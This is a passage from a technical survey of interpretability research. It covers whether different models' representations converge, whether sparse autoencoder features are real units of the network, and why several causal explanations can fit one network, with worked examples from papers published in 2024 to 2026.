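*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the claim that agreement is only local. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper used minimum spanning trees, which connect all *n* inputs with *n* − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The share of links that two networks' trees have in common is a measure of global structure that ignores the links' lengths.

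After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight according to how well the networks agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / *τ*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the rescaled lengths in the two networks, and a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for *τ* = 1 and 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1. At *τ* = 0.01, scores fell to 5.5% of their original value for the trees and 5.8% for the nearest-neighbour lists. The increase with model size also flattened, both locally and globally, which is more informative because a strict enough test would lower almost any score. You et al. conclude that the important division is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

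### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued in October that much of this dispute arises because the groups tested claims of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. From strongest to weakest, two networks can have

- the same distance between every pair of inputs
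- the same distances apart from an overall scale, which gives a CKA of 1
- the same order of all distances, from shortest to longest
- the same ranking of the other inputs by their distance from each input
- the same *k* nearest neighbours for each input.

The order of all distances also determines the minimum spanning tree, but neighbour lists and trees don't determine each other. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues implies that networks agree on the distances themselves, while their main evidence measures only how many nearest neighbours the networks share.

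The ordering alone does not settle who is right, so Shi and colleagues re-examined the evidence and found that spanning trees add little information beyond nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping in that link would shorten the tree. In their data, these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so most of the apparently global agreement is about single nearest neighbours.

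The fall in overlap on larger test sets has been attributed at least partly to a change of scale. In a larger set, each input's 10 nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the same measure tests finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also say that they are testing finer distinctions, so this explanation largely restates their finding. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a test set from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap fell much faster between vision and language models than between two vision models, so vision and language models do seem to differ in their details.

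The most consequential criticism is that the permutation test can make agreement appear to fall as models grow, even when the raw score rises. Chance alignment differs between layers because it depends on how many directions the activations vary along. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to determine the threshold for the best match, even if that match occurs elsewhere. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20. Its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375. If a larger model has a best score of 0.55 but a threshold of 0.35, its calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.31.

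Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trends below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models. A correlation of 1 means that CKA always rises with model size.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

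The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score, but remained in Pythia, where the chance score grew more slowly. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it falls well short of showing that global convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 trend rests on only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant result. The results also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing networks. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found that both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with size at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84. Without it, both fell, with trends of −1.00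 and −0.92. Even the agreement on neighbours, which every group accepts, may therefore not always grow with model size.

### Why agreement leaves content open

Suppose two image classifiers place photographs of wheels next to photographs of round clocks. Even if their neighbour lists match perfectly, that doesn't show whether either network represents wheels, round objects or something else. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Similarity measures only compare patterns of activation, so the disjunction problem arises for two networks just as it does for one.

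Landau and Keren accept that different networks may organise information in similar ways, but deny that this shows the networks represent a single underlying reality. To establish what the activations represent, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content, find out how later parts of the network use those states, and explain how they contribute to success at a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that activations from different kinds of data align, but says there is no good reason to adopt the Platonic explanation that they align because they represent the same reality.

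The objection is sound, and metamers illustrate it. Networks often fail to recognise one another's metamers, so two networks can arrange ordinary photographs alike while responding to different patterns in them. Agreement between networks is still useful evidence that an arrangement is not an accident of one training run.

### Shared data, objectives or world

The world can influence a network only through its training data, so it is hard to tell whether networks converge because they share a world or because they share data. Vision and language models both learn from the internet, where people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect models trained on such overlapping data to agree on broad categories.

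The amount of data also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that pairs of text models agree more on how they arrange common English words than rare ones. The noise in their arrangements seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. This fits either explanation, because more examples improve the estimate of a pattern whether it comes from the world or only from writers' habits.

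Some evidence suggests that training objectives affect whether networks converge. In tests by Huh and colleagues, CLIP, a vision model that learns by matching images with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but the agreement fell after further training on image classification. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical setting, two common objectives lead networks to the same ordering of distances between representations, but not to the same distances. However, in image networks trained on 500,000 pictures, all 64 pairs trained with those two objectives disagreed even about which images were neighbours.

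Networks can also differ when they share an objective and a source of data. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple autoencoders, which only multiply their inputs by weights. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs matched in neighbours or distances within the chosen tolerance, however much data they were trained on. With a penalty on large weights, the pairs matched reliably once they had enough data. Even without the penalty, a linear map could turn one network's activations almost exactly into those of the other, so in this sense the two had learned nearly the same information. Distances between activations can therefore reflect a minor choice in training, even when the networks have learned the same structure in the data.

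The best evidence in these studies that a shared world explains the convergence comes from colour. Language models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange perceived colours. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement without text, by counting how often colours occur near each other in small photographs. Neither a shared data set nor a shared objective easily explains this similarity. However, people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, so human interests could have shaped both. A cleaner test would use recordings that nobody selected, such as those from cameras and microphones left running in the same places.

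### Natural latents

The strongest formal argument that a shared world leads different networks to the same structure is the natural abstraction hypothesis of AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effect on its surroundings depends almost entirely on a few summary quantities such as temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, very different learning systems will settle on the same summaries because they need them to predict the rest of the world.

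Wentworth and David Lorell made this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be photographs of the left and right sides of the same car. A variable Λ is a natural latent of the two photographs if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, one photograph gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either photograph alone is enough to work out Λ.

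If the photographs have only the car's model and colour in common, and each shows both, then the model and colour together are a natural latent. A scratch on the left door is not part of the latent, because the right-hand photograph doesn't show it.

Suppose another network summarises the photographs with a different variable, *M*, that also satisfies mediation. The theorem is that *M* must determine Λ. Once the value of *M* is fixed, the photographs are independent, but each still determines Λ. If Λ could still take two values, the left photograph would determine which one was correct and so give information about the right photograph. That contradicts their independence, so Λ can have only one value for each value of *M*. If *M* also satisfies redundancy, the same argument shows that Λ determines *M*, so the two variables contain the same information.

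The result also holds approximately. Suppose the left photograph leaves up to *ε*₁ bits of uncertainty about Λ, the right one leaves up to *ε*₂ bits, and the photographs still share up to *ε*₃ bits of information once *M* is fixed. Then *M* leaves at most *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Unlike the proof by Huh and colleagues, this result does not require each event to produce exactly one picture and one sentence, or assume anything about how the networks learn.

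The redundancy and mediation conditions bring the two views of perception closer together. Redundancy resembles specification, since each photograph alone is enough to establish the model and colour. Mediation resembles the role constructivists give to a hidden cause, since the latent accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Where a natural latent exists, a network that infers such a cause must also contain the information a detector would pick up.

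But many sets of observations may have no natural latent, or only a very approximate one. The theorem also applies only to systems that model the same observations, and a language model trained on text has not modelled photographs. Finally, the theorem covers what information the systems contain, not how they arrange it. Two networks could both contain the model and colour of every car and still have different neighbours, as the autoencoders did. Overlap scores are therefore weak evidence for or against natural abstractions.

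Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by simulating a world with a known natural latent and training several kinds of network to predict observations of that world. They could use probes to check whether each network contains the latent, and interventions to check whether the network relies on it. They could then remove redundancy, for example by repainting one side of each car in an unrelated colour. If the hypothesis is right, all the accurate networks should contain the latent, while details that appear in only one photograph could differ between networks.

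## Whether features found by sparse autoencoders belong to the network

Researchers have to find the features in one network before they can check whether other networks contain the same ones. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this. An autoencoder might detect units that a language model already computes with, or it might construct a convenient description that the model never uses.

### Training and dictionary size

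The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list *z*, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are biases. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is how active that feature is. Training reduces the loss

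|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The training loss, as in Olshausen and Field's model of image patches, is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty for active features, weighted by *λ*. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*. In both versions, the researcher assumes that few features are active at once, rather than learning this from the network being studied.

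The size of the dictionary affects which features appear. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and photographs of dogs give (4, 3), photographs of cats give (4, −3) and all others give (0, 0). Leaving out the biases and setting *λ* to 1, three possible dictionaries describe a dog as follows:

| Features in the dictionary | Activations for a dog | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 0) | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
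| dog (0.8, 0.6), cat (0.8, −0.6) | 5, 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| animal (1, 0), dog-specific (0, 1), cat-specific (0, −1) | 4, 3, 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Training would shrink these activations slightly to lower the penalty, but the order of the losses would stay the same. An autoencoder with one feature learns "animal". With two features, "animal" splits into "dog" and "cat". Adding a third doesn't bring "animal" back, because describing a dog with an animal feature plus a dog-specific one gives a higher loss than using a single dog feature. This would happen even if the network's next layer used only the direction (1, 0), which indicates whether the photograph shows an animal.

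In 2024, the AI company Anthropic saw such splitting when it trained dictionaries of three sizes on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary with 1 million entries became two features in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million.

### The strong claim and its best evidence

The strongest interpretation of these results is that every activation vector is a sum of discrete, individually meaningful features that the network uses, and that a large enough dictionary would contain them all. Superposition would explain how so many features fit into one layer.

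The best evidence that features belong to the network comes from interventions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude to five times its maximum activation. Asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Other features responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images.

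Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature in layer 18 was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the feature. Reversing the feature's sign removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

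The autoencoder's training loss uses no labels and does not depend on what Llama writes, so it would be surprising if a direction with these effects were only a product of the method. But the experiments show only that some directions have a meaning and an effect, not that the whole computation consists of such directions.

### How meaningful features could mislead

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, focused on this gap in a 2024 critique. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but argues that the strong claim could be false even if every feature in a dictionary looks meaningful.

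Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large dictionary could instead contain nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". All nine would be easy to interpret, although the network has no separate direction for any of them. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every training example. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily a better account of the network.

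The network might also use variables that mean nothing in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the inputs that make it large without knowing the procedure it belongs to.

Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move after searching many moves ahead. In a sense it knows that the move is better, but no part of it contains the reasons. If some of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way, no dictionary of features will list it, so checking every feature for danger could not guarantee that the model is safe.

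These arguments show what is possible but don't establish what happens in Llama or Claude. Smith uses chess only as a clear example and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. The argument about colours and shapes is easier to test because it predicts that dictionaries will depend on how researchers train them.

### Different seeds and sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. Only the random seed that set their starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the features one to one so that their directions were as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder and decoder weights,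 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

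An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its results were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty from the loss above, and they also found more overlap under those conditions.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. More training made features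 more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features filled much the same region of activation space from run to run, so they were not just noise. To see how this can happen, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but each run divided it differently, and a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In such cases the region belongs to the network, but the particular features depend on the autoencoder's starting weights.

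Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives another reason to doubt that the features are basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features between such dictionaries and found that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Features from a large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one, as "dog" in the example above is 0.8 of "animal" plus 0.6 of "dog-specific".

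### Random networks and random dictionaries

A trained network should also give better features than an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on both versions. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of a sample of features from both versions, and used it to judge which words in new passages would activate the feature.

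In the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for the random network as for the trained one. They were close to useless in a control where every word received a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network still carries information about which words it received, and an autoencoder can turn that information into a feature for a single word. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

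The result therefore casts more doubt on the interpretability score than on every feature that scores well. Stability is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, though many features still had convincing explanations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are correct.

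One experiment used autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with each feature's direction required to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.73, and ordinary ones 0.72, on a test of whether editing features could make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The constrained autoencoders' features were almost as easy to interpret as those of ordinary ones.

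This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the limit still leaves features a lot of room to learn. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A feature allowed to turn until its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever direction training moves it towards. When the directions were fixed completely at their random starting points, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the best single feature for recognising a category, such as a text's language or topic, was still right about 70% of the time, as it was with learned directions. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a category by chance.

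Autoencoder features can also be compared with plain probes. If features are the network's own units, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer labelled examples than a probe on the raw activations, and should work better on new data. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which autoencoder features generalised poorly or did worse than other methods in practical applications. The matter isn't closed, since Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition lists a 2026 reply entitled *Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Doing worse than a probe would remove one practical reason for thinking that the features are real, but it would not prove that they are artificial, because researchers fit the probe to the very property it is tested on.

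### Fragile steering

After repeating Anthropic's successes, Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and found them easily. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin", and suppressing it made Llama write "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

The effect of an intervention also depended on its strength. Strengthening a tennis feature slightly changed Llama's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at a strength of 5, mentions of tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8.

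In the coffin case, the feature consistently tracked the letters "coff", both in what activated it and in what it changed, so it may well be a real unit with the wrong label. The soccer case is harder to explain, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers chose words partly at random from the model's predictions, with one fixed seed, so a small disturbance could have tipped the choice towards soccer. They also selected their examples by hand, so the examples show that failures exist but not how common they are. The existence of failures is already a serious problem for anyone who wants to use steering as a safety measure, because the labels don't show which features will have unexpected effects when steered.

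### Curves instead of directions

Some of the instability could arise because networks don't represent everything along straight directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in a day, a year, a colour or a temperature. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together and the days of the week in a cycle. Moving the activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly. The curves therefore affect Llama's output, as do the curves that control its numerical forecasts.

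An autoencoder can describe a curve only in pieces. In the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama, some features were active for one part of the range of years, and others for every year ending in a particular digit. Together these features preserved the curve, but there were many more of them than its shape required. A curve can be divided in many ways, so training with different random seeds can produce different but equally good sets of features.

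This can also make steering miss its target. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding the Wednesday direction to Monday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points at Tuesday and is 25% too far from the centre. Adding it twice gives (0.55, 1.95), which is still closer in direction to Tuesday than to Wednesday and is about twice as far from the centre as any day should be. Steering fails in this example because it moves in a straight line, even though the Wednesday feature is correct.

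Vision models provide similar evidence. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features, with at most eight active for each patch of an image, and it accounted for more than 88% of the variance. Some features that were useful for classifying an object were active everywhere in the picture except on that object.

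Other findings fitted the picture of separate directions less well. The features were more similar to one another than they would be if the network kept them as distinct as possible, and the patches of a single image formed a smooth, connected cloud. Fel and colleagues hypothesise that each patch is a sum of several mixtures, which might place it near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around a typical example rather than a direction that extends indefinitely. The design of transformers makes this plausible, because each attention head computes a weighted average and the layer adds the results. The evidence for the hypothesis is less direct than the evidence from the steering experiments on Llama.

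### Repairs and the state of the dispute

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these results without giving up the method. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many of the failures come from treating each feature as a unit of meaning by itself. They grouped features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and recovered the groups for temperature and colour without specifying them in advance. The procedure also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had described before. However, they call the procedure a workaround because features with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

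Other repairs are meant to make the features themselves more stable. Fel and colleagues required each direction in their DINOv2 dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

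However, recurrence alone can't show that a feature belongs to the network, because all the runs share the same loss. In the animal example, every run with room for two features should find "dog" and "cat", even if the network only uses "animal". One would still have to check what the later layers use.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), from August, defends the features differently. It derives autoencoder features from a structure in which a sentence's vector combines words with their grammatical roles, so one feature might stand for "actor" as the subject. On this account, the features reflect something real in the model, but each combines a word with a role, much like Smith's red circles.

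By late 2026, the idea of a unique and complete list of features had lost much of its support. Smith now thinks the original critique should have been more confident, but notes that people still find autoencoders useful for exploring and debugging models. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. In October, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warned that features may not be reproducible even when dictionaries work well, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden redundancy and mixed meanings among features.

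The evidence is much stronger for the more modest claim that many of the directions and regions these autoencoders find carry content the network uses. Intervention experiments support this claim for the coffee feature in layer 18 and the cycle of weekdays. For most of the tens of thousands of other entries in a typical dictionary, researchers have only a label that another language model generated from examples.

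## Why several explanations can fit one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

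The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several correlations passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. At that threshold, 200 tests on noise would produce about ten such correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

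### Comparison with random networks

A correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. Probes need a different check, because they can do much better than guessing even on an untrained network. As in the tests of sparse autoencoders, a random network's activations still carry information about its input words, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews.

The remedy is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure in question. The researchers train the same kind of probe on *B* copies of the network with random weights and calculate

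*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 20 random copies, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. In a test with 100 random copies and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the success of these probes is not evidence that it does.

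Different null models test different things. To study how Pythia 160M represents geography, the researchers randomised its layers but kept its trained word vectors. A probe predicted the coordinates of places from the word vectors alone with an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 when it used the output of the random layers. The probe did clearly better on the final trained layers than on the random ones, so training the layers helped, but much of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

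### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, like the uncorrected correlations in the random BERT.
- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted kind is inaccurate. For example, linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello model were wrong for at least 20% of squares.
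- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence can't single one out.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures something other than what they claim. An example is reporting that a probe can read sentiment as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler system that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. A question might be "What is the output for this input?" or "What would the output be if this unit were set to zero?" The error of an explanation *e* is

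*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Poor fit means that the lowest achievable error is still high. Non-identifiability means that more than one explanation achieves the lowest error. Null models and larger samples don't help with non-identifiability, because all the competing explanations may describe the trained network perfectly on the questions asked.

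### Causal abstraction

Interventions provide harder questions than probes do. Causal abstraction is a theory of what interventions must show before one can say that a network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it as a common language for many methods, including circuit analysis, steering and sparse autoencoders. The basic test has four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
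2. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to carry that variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy the activations of that part from the source run into the base run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It could first calculate *S* = *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or first calculate *T* = *b* + *c* and then add *a*. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 1, 2). In the source, *S* is 5, so replacing the base's *S* with 5 in the first algorithm gives 5 + 3 = 8. *T* is 3 in the source, so replacing the base's *T* with 3 in the second algorithm gives 1 + 3 = 4.

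If the network has two hidden units, one holding *a* + *b* and the other *c*, copying the first unit gives 8, as the first algorithm predicts. Copying the second unit gives 5, and copying both gives 7. None of these results is 4, which the second algorithm predicts, so the test rules out that algorithm.

Now suppose the network has three hidden units that hold *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output unit that adds them. Copying the values of the first two units gives 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, and copying those of the last two gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Both algorithms pass, and would for any pair of inputs, even though this network adds all three numbers in one step.

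Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activation vector into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, a standard method, uses a rotation as the map and trains it to make the outputs agree as often as possible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

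### Exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the possible explanations. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which logic gates the network combines to compute XOR, and where in the network each gate is.

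One search strategy is to find circuits first and then interpret them. The researchers tested every circuit, meaning every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

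A single unit can have several interpretations, depending on where we divide its activation into "0" and "1". Suppose its activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is on, 0.4 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The unit is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.2 and an AND gate if it is 0.7.

The other strategy starts with the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for parts of the network that could carry each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

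The median number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any of these circuits can be joined to the unchanged earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many valid circuits. They made those last layers only three units wide so that they could search them. The experiment shows that the problem also occurs with more realistic data, but it provides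 little evidence about wide layers.

### When the mapping does the work

Alignment maps create a further problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
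- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's intermediate variable itself, and choose new activations that produce the required output, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network. The proof doesn't apply to the adding network with two hidden units because that network doesn't meet the second condition. Its activations are 3 and 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map can recover *b* + *c* from them. Language models seem to come close to meeting this condition in practice.

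In experiments, the maps could fit even networks that fail the last condition. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. A flexible nonlinear map fitted this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

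The flexible map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had apparently memorised how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies by distinguishing implementation from explanation. Even a complicated mapping lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm predicts, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But people usually want an explanation to predict what happens in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general algorithm for sameness, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. A mapping that only works for the inputs used to find it can't support such predictions. On this view, researchers should use only mappings that match how the system works and generalises, and the right restriction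 may differ between systems.

This is a good reply, and the failure on new names supports it. But it doesn't give researchers a way to decide in advance which maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests using established linguistic theory to decide which variables and structures to look for.

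Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough. *Parasite Features*, a November follow-up (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions. Suppose a model's activations include a number *g*, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and a number *n*, which makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. The model never uses *g* to choose the verb.

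The map's new coordinates are *u* = *g* and *w* = *g* − *n*, so (*u*, *w*) is (−1, 0) for the man and (1, 2) for the woman. Copying *u* from the woman into the man's sentence gives (1, 0), which converts back to *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Only the map links gender to the verb, so the swap wrongly suggests that the model chooses verbs by gender.

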